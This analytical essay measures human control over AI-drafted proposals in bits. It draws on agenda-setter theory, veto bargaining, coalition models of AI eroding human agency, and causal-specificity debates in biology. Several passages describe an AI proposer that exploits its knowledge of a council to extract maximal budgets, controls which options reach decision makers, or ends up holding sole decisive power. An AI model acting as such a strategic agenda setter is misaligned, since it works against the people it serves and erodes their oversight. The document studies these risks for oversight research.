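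The cost of this kind of control is the number of votes. A council that prefers the first plan votes once, one that prefers the second votes twice, and so on up to seven votes for either of the last two plans. The average is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375 votes

The AI system could ask better questions. "Do you want a building?" cuts the eight plans to four, "The clinic or the library?" cuts them to two, and a third question leaves one, so the council always needs exactly 3 answers. No set of yes-or-no questions does better on average. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) recounts that any strategy in the game of twenty questions needs, on average, at least as many questions as the entropy of the hidden item, and that the best strategy needs less than one question more than the entropy.

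Offering a single plan amounts to asking "Is it this one?", which is usually a poor question. Dagan and colleagues prove that if the items have an order, adding the question "Does it come before this one?" is enough to keep the average number of questions within one of the entropy, whatever the probabilities. An AI system could find a council's preferred spending level with these two kinds of question, asking mostly whether it is below some amount and sometimes whether it is exactly that amount.

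If the AI system can offer only one plan at a time, the order matters when some plans are more popular than others. *Guesswork with Quantum Side Information* (2020) credits the information theorist James Massey with proving that guessing items from most to least probable takes the fewest guesses on average. With eight equally likely plans, every order takes the same average number of offers.

The count also changes if the last plan needs an explicit "yes". Gill and Wu (2010), in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes*, point out that real games end when somebody names the object and hears "yes", while the textbook solution stops as soon as only one possibility is left. If the city's rules require a yes vote on whatever it builds, the one-by-one method takes 4.5 votes on average instead of 4.375. Halving takes 3.5, since half of the plans need one more question to confirm them. With only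 four equally likely plans, single offers and halving both average 2.5 votes, and Gill and Wu show that single offers take fewer on average whenever the four are not equally likely.

With eight plans, repeated veto takes the council about one extra vote. For the ten-line budget, the council could find its preferred option in 20 answers by halving, while offering budgets one at a time would take about 524,000 votes on average. Voting once a minute, day and night, the council would need about a year.

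Leniency gives a council more control in a single vote but less when it can veto one plan after another. If the AI system offers the plans in order, the council that accepts any building when it wants a building, and any open ground when it wants open ground, always ends up with either the clinic or the park. That is 1 bit, however many more plans the AI system would offer. The strict council starts with 0.54 bits and reaches 3 as the offers continue. Repeated vetoes therefore let people steer only if they keep rejecting plans they could accept.

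It also depends on a rule that the AI system must propose a new plan after each rejection. Otherwise, the system could stop early or order its plans so that the council gives up at a point convenient for the system, a problem for the theory of strategic proposers. Baum and Laux note that a person's role depends on how we define the decision. Someone in a self-driving car may have to confirm each lane change, while the car follows the route it picks unless they object. Similarly, each vote on the lot is a veto when taken as a separate decision, but all the votes together can amount to an instruction.

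Counting information over several rounds needs some care. Suppose the AI system shuffles the eight plans before it starts. A council that wants the clinic is then as likely as any other to accept the third offer, so the votes alone carry 0 bits about the preference, although the outcome carries 3. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a human who reacts to what has already happened, since each action then reflects past events as well as the goal. They use directed information, also from Massey, which is the sum over rounds of the bits that the actions so far carry about the next state, given everything that has already happened. They prove that goal revelation never exceeds this sum, and that the two are equal if the goal and the events so far determine every action.

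The strict council meets that condition. Its first vote contributes 0.54 bits and its second 0.52, after allowing for the councils that have already said yes. The contributions fall to 0.25 bits by the seventh vote and total 3 bits.

### An AI system that already knows

Now suppose the AI system knows the council well enough to predict its preferred plan correctly every time. It drafts that plan, and the council approves. If we set the preference with the die, the outcome follows it exactly, so the preference settles 3 bits, as many as under free instruction. The approvals carry no information, because the answer is always yes and its entropy is 0. A council that approved every plan without reading it would have left the same record. The general bound still holds, but all 3 bits come from the proposal's term and none from the answer's.

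Whether this council is in control depends partly on what "control" means. Chin and colleagues hold that it means achieving what we want rather than dictating what other things do. By that definition, 3 bits is a fair description of the control in a city that always gets the plan its council prefers. Someone who worries about what would happen if the AI system changed will care more about the vote.

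We can separate the two routes by holding one variable fixed while changing another, as in the conditional version of Ay and Polani's information flow that *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) describes. If we hold the answer at yes and vary the preference, the outcome still carries 3 bits, all of them through the AI system's reading of the council. If we instead hold the draft at the clinic, a strict council would reject it seven times in eight, so the outcome carries 0.54 bits. If the council has stopped reading the drafts, it approves the clinic every time and the outcome carries 0 bits.

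The two councils have identical records because both approved a correct draft every time. They would differ only on a wrong draft, so a city that wanted to know which council it had would need to secretly submit one from time to time.

We get a third figure if a coin decides each vote while the AI system goes on drafting the preferred plan. The coin settles whether the city builds that plan or leaves the lot empty, which is 1 bit. So the same city gives 3 bits for the preference, 0 for the approvals as the council actually casts them and 1 for an approval decided by a coin, and all three figures are correct. Simoes and colleagues make the choice between such figures explicit by attaching to every measurement an "intervention protocol", which specifies the variable that someone sets and the probability of each setting.

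Setting answers can also make people look more powerful than they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare goal revelation with empowerment, the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about later states. In one example, a human has three moves and wants to reach one of four rooms. One robot blocks the way to the rooms but lets the human flip any of seven unrelated switches, so empowerment is 9 bits and goal revelation is 0. Another robot freezes the switches and opens the rooms, so empowerment is 3.70 bits and goal revelation is 2 bits. A robot built to maximize empowerment would therefore free the switches and block the rooms. The corresponding menu for the city would offer the clinic in four colors. The council's answer could then settle 2 bits about the paint and none about what the city does with the lot.

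The measure in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* counts only what a person types. The researchers tested it on paper abstracts, news, patents and poems that language models wrote from less and less material: a full text to polish, a summary, a title and, except for the poems, only a subject. The measured human share fell at each step. Three annotators also judged which of two texts had more human contribution, and they agreed with the measure on about 96% of 1,500 pairs, though these were all pairs that the measure had scored clearly apart. These results support counting bits in instructions, but the share would be 0 for the council whose AI system already knows its preference, even though a change in that preference would change what the city builds.

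Most real requests fall between silence and a complete instruction. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models a user who sends a limited signal about a preference and can make it clearer with more effort, while the AI system fills in the rest from what it knows about the population. In the city example, the council might say only "a building". If the AI system then picks one of the four buildings at random, or because it is the usual choice elsewhere, the council's preference settles only 1 bit, though the finished plan will still look complete and specific. If the AI system instead fills in the same request from an accurate picture of this particular council, the council's preference settles all 3 bits.

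### Who writes the menu

We can also measure how much the AI system determines by holding the council's preference fixed and varying the proposal. Suppose the AI system makes the menu by picking one plan at random from each pair of near substitutes. The council then determines which pair wins (2 bits), and the AI system determines which plan from that pair the city builds (1 bit).

If the roles are reversed, the council draws up the list of four, either all the buildings or all the open ground, and the AI system picks one of them at random. The council then has 1 bit and the system has 2. There are still eight possible outcomes and a list of four, and only who writes the list and who picks from it has changed. The split is also 1 bit for the council and 2 for the system when the system chooses a draft at random and a lenient council votes on it. Under free instruction, the council specifies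 the outcome, so the system has 0 bits.

The number of bits the council's preference settles also depends on what the writer of the menu knows. Suppose the AI system always includes the council's preferred plan and fills the other three places at random. The council always picks its favorite, so its preference settles all 3 bits. The menu accounts for 1 bit, because it narrows eight possibilities to four, and the pick accounts for the other 2. If the menu were written without regard to the council's wishes, the preference would settle only 2 bits, but someone watching the meeting could not tell the two cases apart.

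An analyst who reports a number of bits therefore has to say which variable someone set, how many rounds the count covers and who wrote the menu. A council can have 3 bits whether it names its plan, may reject seven others first, or has only ever said yes.

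## When the proposer anticipates the veto

An AI system that can predict which plan a council prefers may use the prediction to please the council, but a proposer with its own aim can use it to get more of what it wants. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how this happens in towns where a public agency drafts a budget and the residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending falls back to a status quo that the law usually sets, such as zero or last year's amount.

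Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the "agenda setter". They assume it knows what the voters want and tries to get the largest budget it can. A school superintendent, for example, may want a large budget out of a sincere belief in spending more on schools, and may also enjoy running a large agency. Nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot, so a voter who would like a smaller budget cannot hold out for one. Each voter approves any proposal that is at least as good as the status quo, so the setter asks for the largest budget that a majority will approve.

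### A library budget

In an invented example, a library uses an AI system to draft its yearly budget, and its managers have set the system to get as much money as possible. The city council can accept or reject the draft. If it rejects the draft, the library gets nothing and closes, so the status quo is 0. The council's ideal budget is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 million dollars, each equally likely, and its loss is the distance in millions between that ideal and what the city spends.

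A council that wants to spend 30 on the library finds spending 60 as bad as closing it, because both are 30 away from its ideal. If we assume, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent voter says yes, the council will accept any draft up to 60. In general, it accepts anything up to twice its ideal.

An AI system that knows the council's ideal budget therefore asks for twice as much, and the council always agrees. The five ideals lead to five different budgets (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100), so the council's preference determines log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of the outcome. A council that set the budget itself would also have 2.32 bits, but it would lose nothing. With only a veto, the council loses 30 on average, as much as if the library closed every year.

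If the system doesn't know the council's ideal, it must choose one draft for all five cases. A draft of 20 always passes, so it brings in 20 on average. A draft of 40 passes four times in five and brings in 32 on average, and the averages for 60, 80 and 100 are 36, 32 and 20, so the system proposes 60. Councils that want 30, 40 or 50 accept, while councils that want 10 or 20 let the library close. The outcome now has two possible values, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.97 bits.

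| Procedure | Bits | Average budget | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council sets the budget | 2.32 | 30 | 0 |
| Veto, and the proposer knows the ideal | 2.32 | 60 | 30 |
| Veto, and the proposer doesn't know it | 0.97 | 36 | 18 |
| No veto, and the proposer can spend up to 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 |

The council is better off when the proposer knows less about its preference, even though that preference then settles fewer bits. If the proposer learns only whether the council's ideal is at least 40, it proposes 80 if so and 40 if not, and only a council whose ideal is 10 refuses. The preference settles 1.52 bits and the average loss is 22. Both figures fall between those for a proposer that knows nothing and one that knows everything.

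With the informed system, all 2.32 bits reach the outcome through the draft, as they did when the AI system already knew which plan the council preferred for the empty lot. With the uninformed system, all 0.97 bits come from the vote. If we hold the draft at 60 and vary only the council's ideal, the vote determines 0.97 bits of the outcome in both cases.

A council in this position has a reason to hide what it wants. If it wants 40 but convinces the system that it wants only 20, the system proposes 40 and the council gets what it wants. This would stop working once the system expected it. With a helpful AI system, by contrast, the council would want to tell the system as much as possible.

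### What the veto guarantees

The informed proposer leaves the council exactly as well off as the status quo would. The council can guarantee itself that much by saying no, whatever the proposer knows. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses this kind of guarantee to interpret agenda control, the power to keep options from being considered, which the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz described in 1962. On this reading, agenda control reduces what a person can guarantee before anyone disputes a particular choice. A council that can set any budget can guarantee itself a loss of 0, but if it can only accept or reject drafts, it can guarantee itself only the loss it has under the status quo.

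The status quo therefore matters a great deal. Romer and Rosenthal prove that a worse status quo leads to a larger approved budget, provided that the status quo is below what the median voter wants. Suppose that the library receives a fixed sum after a rejection, and that the system knows the council's ideal:

| Status quo | Budgets for ideals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | Average budget | Bits | Average loss |
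|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 2.32 | 30 |
| 10 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 2.32 | 20 |
| 20 | 20, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 44 | 1.92 | 14 |
| 30 | 30, 30, 30, 50, 70 | 42 | 1.37 | 12 |
| 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 60 | 44 | 0.72 | 14 |
| 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The council's preference determines about one bit less of the outcome when the status quo is 30 than when it is 0, but the council's average loss falls from 30 to 12. A council that looked only at the bits would prefer a status quo of 0 or 10, even though its average loss is higher with either than with 30.

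Most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them than if every tax needs their approval, a result that Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". In the table, letting the library have 20 without a vote halves the council's loss. For the same reason, they were skeptical of zero-base budgeting, which makes an agency justify its whole budget from zero. When nobody wants to lose a program, the prospect of a zero budget strengthens the agency's bargaining position, although reformers hoped the practice would eliminate wasteful programs.

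Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve, although under standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a plan even though they would all prefer a cheaper replacement.

The proposer's aim also matters. Romer and Rosenthal consider a setter that is the group with the highest ideal budget and seeks no more than that budget. If the library's managers want 50, the informed system asks for 20, 40, 50, 50 and 50 in the five cases. The average loss drops to 12 even though the status quo is still 0, and the preference determines 1.37 bits of the outcome.

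### More offers, same trap

A council that accepts only its favorite plan can steer by rejecting one proposal after another, but only if it is willing to wait. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to setters who are unsure how many of their supporters will turn out and who may call several elections. Voters in this model treat each vote as the last, so a setter does best by starting with a high request and lowering it after each defeat.

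The same tactic works on the library's council. Suppose the AI system doesn't know the ideal but may make two offers, and the council judges each offer only against closing the library. The system's best plan is to ask for 80 and then, if the council refuses, for 40. This gives the same result as when the system knew whether the ideal was at least 40 (1.52 bits and an average loss of 22). With five offers, it can ask for 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 in turn. Whatever its ideal, the council accepts the first offer that is no worse than closing the library, so the system gets as much as if it had known the ideal from the start.

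A council that wanted 40 and knew that an offer of 40 was coming would reject 80 and wait. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* describes how American presidents sometimes veto a bill they would accept, in the hope that Congress will send back a better one. They risk getting no bill at all, and a veto usually does kill less important legislation.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model on Oregon's schools. A school district there could raise a certain amount, the fall-back, without a vote, but needed the voters' approval every year to raise more. The fall-back depended on the district's finances in 1916, plus 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current school boards. In many districts it was zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low fall-back will spend more. If voters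 could always get the budget that the median voter wanted, the fall-back would make no difference.

The data supported the prediction. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that studies that took the fall-back into account explained spending significantly better than the standard median-voter model. The setter's threat was especially strong in districts whose fall-back was too small to keep the schools open. Some districts did close their schools for several months after voters rejected the budget, though this was very rare.

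However, the evidence did not fit a fully informed setter. A setter who knew the voters' preferences exactly would ask for the most that half of them would accept, so every vote would be close to 50% and no proposal would need a second try. Of 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971, only 69 passed their first proposal. Another 25 passed one on the second try, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Some of these defeats may have been deliberate gambles, because a setter with several chances can start with a proposal that it expects voters to reject. Ladha and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that school officials learned from the size of a defeat when they drew up the next proposal, and found none.

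The school officials of 1971 were thus closer to the library's uninformed AI system than to its informed one. An AI system with a long record of a council's votes and messages might make fewer such mistakes. By the arithmetic in the library example, the council's preference would then settle more bits, but the council would be worse off unless the two had the same aim.

The Oregon studies also found that voters didn't fully notice state grants to their schools. These grants were part of the fall-back, so voters thought rejecting a budget would be worse than it was, and setters got larger budgets. In the library example, if the status quo is 20 but the council believes it is 0, an informed system can still get 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the average loss rises from 14 to 30. An AI system that writes the draft will often also write the summary of what happens if the council rejects it.

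From 1987 to 1990, Oregon changed the fall-back with a "safety net" that guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars, even if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited setters' ability to use the fall-back as a threat. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, because changing the rule is closer to intervening on the status quo. It also suggests that people who can only veto a proposal can gain a lot from a better status quo.

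### Vetoes that nobody casts

In the library example, the council never rejects a draft from the informed system. The veto still matters, because without it the system would take 100 every time and the average loss would be 70. The system asks for less only because it expects the council to refuse anything higher.

Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official in the British Foreign Office, once remarked that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. But officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and they avoided policies that they would have had to abandon. Counting reversals therefore understates the public's influence on policy.

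The presidential veto has the same structure. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* studies how presidents facing a hostile Congress use vetoes and veto threats to win concessions. From 1945 to 1992, presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills passed while one party held the presidency and the other controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20%. These figures understate the veto's influence, because Congress can avoid a veto by changing a bill before passing it.

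Cameron argues that an actual veto usually requires both a disagreement and a lack of information. If Congress knew exactly what the president would accept, it could write the bill to fit. In the library example, too, rejections occur only when the AI system doesn't know the council's ideal. Cameron also found that when Congress passed a vetoed bill again, the new version was often closer to the president's position, and that compromises were common after a veto threat.

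Frequent vetoes aren't a reliable sign of power either. Congress sometimes passes a popular bill expecting the president to veto it, because it would rather have a campaign issue than a law. The president then loses public support by vetoing it.

Measuring the full effect of the veto would require presidents without one, but every US president has had the power to veto. Cameron calls this the "no institutional variation" problem. Researchers cannot remove the veto, but they can compare American states, whose governors have different powers, or use a model to work out what Congress would have done without it. The figures in the last row of the library's first table come from such a model and depend entirely on the assumption that the proposer wants as much as possible.

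Unlike the library's council, presidents can also change the status quo themselves. A president can direct a federal agency to adopt a policy, then veto any bill that would undo it. In 2008 Congress passed a bill forbidding agencies to use waterboarding, President Bush vetoed it, and Congress failed to override the veto, so the practice remained available. Being able to choose the status quo makes a president's veto far more useful than the council's, which protects an empty library.

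Anticipation makes it hard to monitor human control by counting how often people overrule an AI system. Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) includes this count among the trends worth watching. In the library example, the council rejects 40% of drafts from an uninformed system and none from an informed one. The rate would also be zero if the system always proposed the council's ideal budget, or if the council had started approving drafts without reading them. The average loss is 30 with the informed system that asks for as much as it can get, and 0 with the one that proposes the ideal budget.

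People may also go along with a proposal because the proposer has influenced their judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which 50 practitioners made 86% of their analytical choices in the direction that a coin flip had assigned to their AI agent.

### Counting who can decide

Boudreaux's interview draws on a model that treats control as a matter of who has the power to decide. The model comes from *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), which uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. The model's central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would lose this power if any member left.

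Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also distinguish three ways AI can reduce human agency. People may lose their part in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain a part (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control). Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle, because the AI system casts no vote and people may never learn which options it left out.

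We can compare these metrics with mutual information using a small invented example. A council of five decides by majority whether to spend a grant on roads or schools. To measure its influence, we set each member's preference by a fair coin flip, and the members vote accordingly. Then we change the procedure in each of the three ways. Two members lose their votes, or two AI systems gain votes and cast them at random, or an AI system drops schools from the agenda and the council chooses between two road projects.

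| Procedure | Minimal coalitions in the vote | Bits settled by all five members' preferences | Bits settled by one member's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members vote | 10 groups of three people | 1 | 0.10 |
| Two members lose their votes | 3 groups of two people | 1 | 0.19 for those who vote, 0 for the others |
| Two AI systems gain votes | 35 groups of four, of which 30 include an AI system | 0.49 | 0.07 |
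| An AI system drops schools | 10 groups of three people | 0 | 0 |

When two members lose their votes, the council's joint figure stays at 1 bit because the remaining members' preferences still determine the outcome, but the coalitions change immediately. That figure doesn't measure how many people share control, so an analyst who wants to detect disenfranchisement has to calculate each member's bits separately or count coalitions.

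Both approaches account for the two AI votes, but mutual information also depends on how the AI systems vote. Their random votes cut the council's influence by about half, though they cast only two of the seven votes. If both always voted with the majority of the human members, the council would keep its full bit of influence, but the list of minimal coalitions would be the same as with random votes.

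Agenda control doesn't change which coalitions can win a vote. Any three members can still settle whatever question comes before them, but their preference between roads and schools no longer affects the outcome. The coalitions change only if we count the AI system as a participant whose cooperation every new proposal needs. Three members can then still block a proposal, but they need the AI system to pass one. Social choice theorists call a comparable arrangement an oligarchy. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) explains that each member of such a group can block a collective preference, so the power to block is more widespread than the power to decide. Counting the AI system as a participant shows that the council has lost the power to choose for itself and kept only a veto. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether AI systems shape the alternatives that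 reach human decision makers.

Even this version of the count treats a veto over one draft the same as a choice among a thousand drafts, because in both cases the council and the AI system need each other. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) helps connect the two approaches by describing power in terms of menus, the sets of results that a person can choose between given what everyone else does. In a vote, a person is decisive if their menu is {Yes, No} and not decisive if it contains only one of them. In the council of five, a given member is decisive when the other four split evenly, which has a probability of 37.5%. Decisiveness in voting therefore marks the step from one option to two, and mutual information can also measure increases beyond two.

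Coalition counts also leave out the status quo. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, any two of the three voters can pass a proposal, whatever the state of the old bridge. But as the old bridge improves, the voter whom the highway department has to satisfy changes several times, and the approved cost falls.

The measures differ most seriously when an AI system decides alone. Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition were one AI system that predicted the council's majority perfectly and always followed it, the council's preferences would still settle 1 bit, as much as when the members voted. The composition of the coalition, however, would show that no human had any power to decide. Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to take the power back because the AI system would have to agree to return it,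 people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Mutual information describes how the outcome responds to the council's preferences under the present system, so it would stay at 1 bit until the AI system stopped following them.

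## Which distribution of preferences to assume

So far, most of the council's preferences have come from rolling a fair die. Real councils don't want every plan equally often, and a loaded die would give different figures. *Measuring Causal Specificity* shows how much the choice of distribution matters, using a small model of a cell that makes RNA, the working copy of a gene. The DNA acts as a dial with four positions, because it can have any of four sequences and each leads to a different RNA. Polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, is either present or absent, and it acts as a switch because the cell makes no RNA without it.

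If every state is equally likely, the DNA and the polymerase each carry 1 bit about the RNA. If polymerase is present 90% of the time, the DNA carries 1.8 bits and the polymerase 0.47, although the chemistry is the same. When polymerase is present a fraction p of the time and there are n equally likely sequences, the bits are

DNA: p log₂ n

Polymerase: −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If polymerase is present only 10% of the time, the DNA drops to 0.2 bits while the polymerase stays at 0.47, so the polymerase looks like the more specific cause.

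An AI system's contribution to a budget similarly depends on how often the council approves its drafts. Philosophers of biology have given three answers to which probabilities to use, and each has a counterpart for preferences.

### Three answers from biology

In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) takes up John Stuart Mill's puzzle of whether anything besides our own interests justifies treating some factors as causes and others as background. A fire needs oxygen as much as a spark, but we rarely say that oxygen caused it. Waters answers that some factors actually vary and others don't. Every house in a town has oxygen, so oxygen can't explain why one house burned down and its neighbors did not.

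Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, sets out Waters's test in detail. Take a population whose members differ in some effect, and change the suspected cause in one member to a value that another member already has. If the effect changes, the cause is an "actual difference maker" in that population. In bacteria, DNA passes this test for the proteins that cells make, but the machinery that builds the proteins fails because it doesn't vary in any relevant way. On this view, we calculate bits from the actual probabilities of the cause's states.

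Woodward considered the states a cause could take, whether or not it ever takes them. He dropped Lewis's restriction to alterations "not too distant" from what actually happened. The simplest way to turn Woodward's view into a calculation is to treat every possible state as equally likely.

The two approaches give very different results for a fruit fly gene called DSCAM, which makes a protein on the surface of nerve cells. Before a cell uses the RNA copy of a gene, it cuts out some parts and joins the rest, which biologists call splicing. Cells can splice the DSCAM copy in 38,016 ways, each of which can produce a different protein. All the neurons in one fly's brain have the same DSCAM sequence, so Griffiths and colleagues calculated 15.2 bits for splicing and 0 for DNA under actual variation. That is a sensible answer if we want to know why the neurons in one brain differ, but a poor one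 if we want to know whether the DNA matters, since a different sequence would make a different protein.

The DNA has more bits when we compare a wider population of cells. In a family of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 splice variants each, the DNA has 6.6 bits and splicing has 7.2. The answer under actual variation therefore depends on which cells we compare.

Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, also points out that the DSCAM figure treats all 38,016 variants as equally likely, because nobody had good data on how common each one is. If one variant made up 90% and the others shared the rest equally, the figure would be only about 2 bits. Weber's main worry, which more data would not remove, is that figures based on actual frequencies change so much with the context that they are hard to compare.

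Sometimes the RNA does not vary. Red blood cell precursors make only hemoglobin, and Matthaei and Nirenberg, in the experiment that helped crack the genetic code, gave a cell extract an artificial RNA made of a single repeated letter. By Waters's test, the RNA made no actual difference in either case, although biologists describe its role there as they do elsewhere. Waters could reply that if all cells were like this, nobody would think genes had a special role.

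Weber objects to counting every possible state because it would make transfer RNA as specific a cause of proteins as a gene's message. Transfer RNAs are adaptor molecules that match each three-letter "word" of the message to a building block of protein. Someone who swapped these adaptors after every step of protein building could make any protein of a given length from a single message. But no cell does this, and biologists regard the adaptors as part of the machinery that reads the message.

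Weber's own answer is to count only relevant changes. A change is relevant if natural processes could cause it with more than negligible probability and the rest of the organism would still work normally. A mutation in one letter of a gene qualifies, but swapping the adaptors at every step does not. Weber supports this with an example from Hitchcock and Knobe, in which a student fails a test after staying out drinking. She would have passed if she had gone to bed early, and she would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher before grading it, but only the early night is worth considering.

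For DSCAM, Weber argues that this rule leaves splicing at 15.2 bits. Enzymes that recognized different splice signals would find almost none in the same RNA, so the cell would stop splicing that RNA instead of producing new variants. For DNA, however, the rule includes far more variation than actually occurs. If mutations could put any of the 20 amino acids at just four places in the protein, they could produce 160,000 versions, or 17.3 bits if all were equally likely.

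Weber's answer is incomplete because a list of relevant states doesn't give their probabilities, so we still need to choose a distribution over them. Griffiths and colleagues also argued that relevance is not enough without a timescale, since the splicing machinery itself changes over evolutionary time. The debate is still open. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes philosophers looking for features, such as specificity and stability, that make some causes more valuable in explanations, while accepting that practical interests play some part.

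### From genes to preferences

For human control, the three answers correspond to the preferences people actually hold, any preferences they could hold, and those they might plausibly come to hold. In the city with eight plans for its empty lot, suppose the council has wanted a park every year on record, but an election, a new report or a change in the neighborhood could plausibly lead it to want a garden, a playground or the clinic instead. The AI system drafts the clinic, and under the veto the council approves it only if the clinic is its preferred plan.

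| Preferences counted | Free instruction | Veto on the clinic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Those the council has held (always the park) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Any of the eight, equally likely | 3 bits | 0.54 bits |
| The four plausible ones, equally likely | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |

A veto and free instruction give the same result under the council's actual preferences, because this council has only ever wanted a park. A city that relied on those preferences would conclude that the choice between the two procedures does not matter, and might regret its choice if the next election brings in a council that wants something else.

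Counting every possible preference has the opposite fault. The ten-line budget has more than a million versions, which gives a council that sets every line 20 bits. But nearly all of them fund each service more or less at random, so no council would want them. Suppose that a council plausibly wants either last year's budget or one that changes a single line. With four funding levels per line, that makes 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 budgets, or 4.95 bits. If it might change up to two lines, there are 436 budgets and 8.8 bits. Either way, most of the 20 bits come from budgets that the council would never choose.

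The distribution to assume also depends on the timescale. A council may change one or two lines of its budget in a year, but over thirty years, with new members and new problems, it could rewrite all of it. Anyone worried about a slow loss of control should therefore include a wider range of preferences than someone designing this year's approval form.

Weber adds that we must apply the same standard of relevance to every cause we compare. If we limit the council to plausible preferences, we should limit the AI system to plausible drafts. When a coin flip decides the vote and the system picks its draft at random from all million budgets, the draft contributes about 10 bits. If the system picks only from the 31 budgets that differ from last year's in at most one line, the draft contributes 2.4 bits and the council's vote 0.9. Comparing a system that could draft anything with a council that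 wants only sensible things would greatly overstate the system's role.

Lewis's "not too distant" condition suggests an even narrower range, which separates a veto from steering more sharply. In the library example, the uninformed AI system proposes 60 million dollars, and a council accepts only if its ideal is at least 30 million. Suppose a council's ideal is 40 million but might easily have been 30 or 50 million. If we count only those three ideals, a veto gives the council 0 bits, because it would accept the proposal in each case. Setting the budget itself would give it log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

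For a council whose ideal is 30, the neighboring ideals are 20 and 40. It would refuse the draft if its ideal were 20, so the veto is worth 0.92 bits. A veto therefore responds to small changes in preference only when the council is close to changing its vote, while steering responds to them everywhere. Averaging over all five ideals hides this difference between councils.

### The same dispute about votes

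Political scientists have argued about a very similar choice for decades. To measure how much power a voting system gives each member, they often use an index that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965. It is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome if every vote is an independent fair coin flip. For the council of five that decides by majority, the index is 37.5%.

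The index can show features of a voting system that are not obvious from the vote totals. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four districts with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. The three larger districts have equal power because any two of them can outvote the other two districts. The smallest has no power because its two votes can never change the result.

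We can also express the index in bits. Hold the other members' votes fixed and let a fair coin set one member's vote. If that vote is decisive, it determines 1 bit of the outcome, and otherwise it determines 0. The average is the probability of being decisive, so the Penrose-Banzhaf index is a measure of causal specificity with equally likely votes. If the member votes yes with probability q instead, independently of the others, the formula becomes

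bits = (probability of being decisive) × (entropy of the member's own vote)

A member of the five-person council who votes yes nine times in ten has 0.375 × 0.47 = 0.18 bits. A member who always votes yes has 0 bits, even though changing that vote would change the outcome as often as changing anyone else's.

Gelman and colleagues accept the index's mathematics but reject its assumption that people vote as if by flipping coins. Coin flips tend to balance out in large numbers, so the model predicts that large elections will be very close in percentage terms. In an election with n voters, it makes the chance that one vote is decisive proportional to 1/√n. With 10,000 voters, the chance is about 1 in 125.

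If we instead forecast 53% for one party, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, the chance that one vote decides an election with 10,000 voters is about 1 in 1,300. With a million voters and the same forecast, the chance falls a hundredfold, while the coin-flip model predicts only a tenfold drop.

The elections that Gelman and colleagues studied look much more like the forecast. For presidential votes in American states from 1960 to 2000, they fitted a curve in which the winning margin is proportional to a power of the number of voters. The coin-flip model predicts an exponent of −0.5, and an exponent of 0 would mean that the number of voters makes no difference to the margin. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16. The exponents for elections to American state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and for national elections in Europe, were also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

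They then tested why the model fails. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, removed the national swing and assigned the districts to states at random. In these simulated elections the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts. Real votes are not independent like coin flips, because events such as a recession or a scandal move many voters in the same direction.

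The assumed distribution of preferences affects how many votes a constitution should give to districts of different sizes. The coin-flip model implies that giving districts votes in proportion to population gives voters in large districts too much power, and that votes in proportion to the square root of population would be fairer. Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair.

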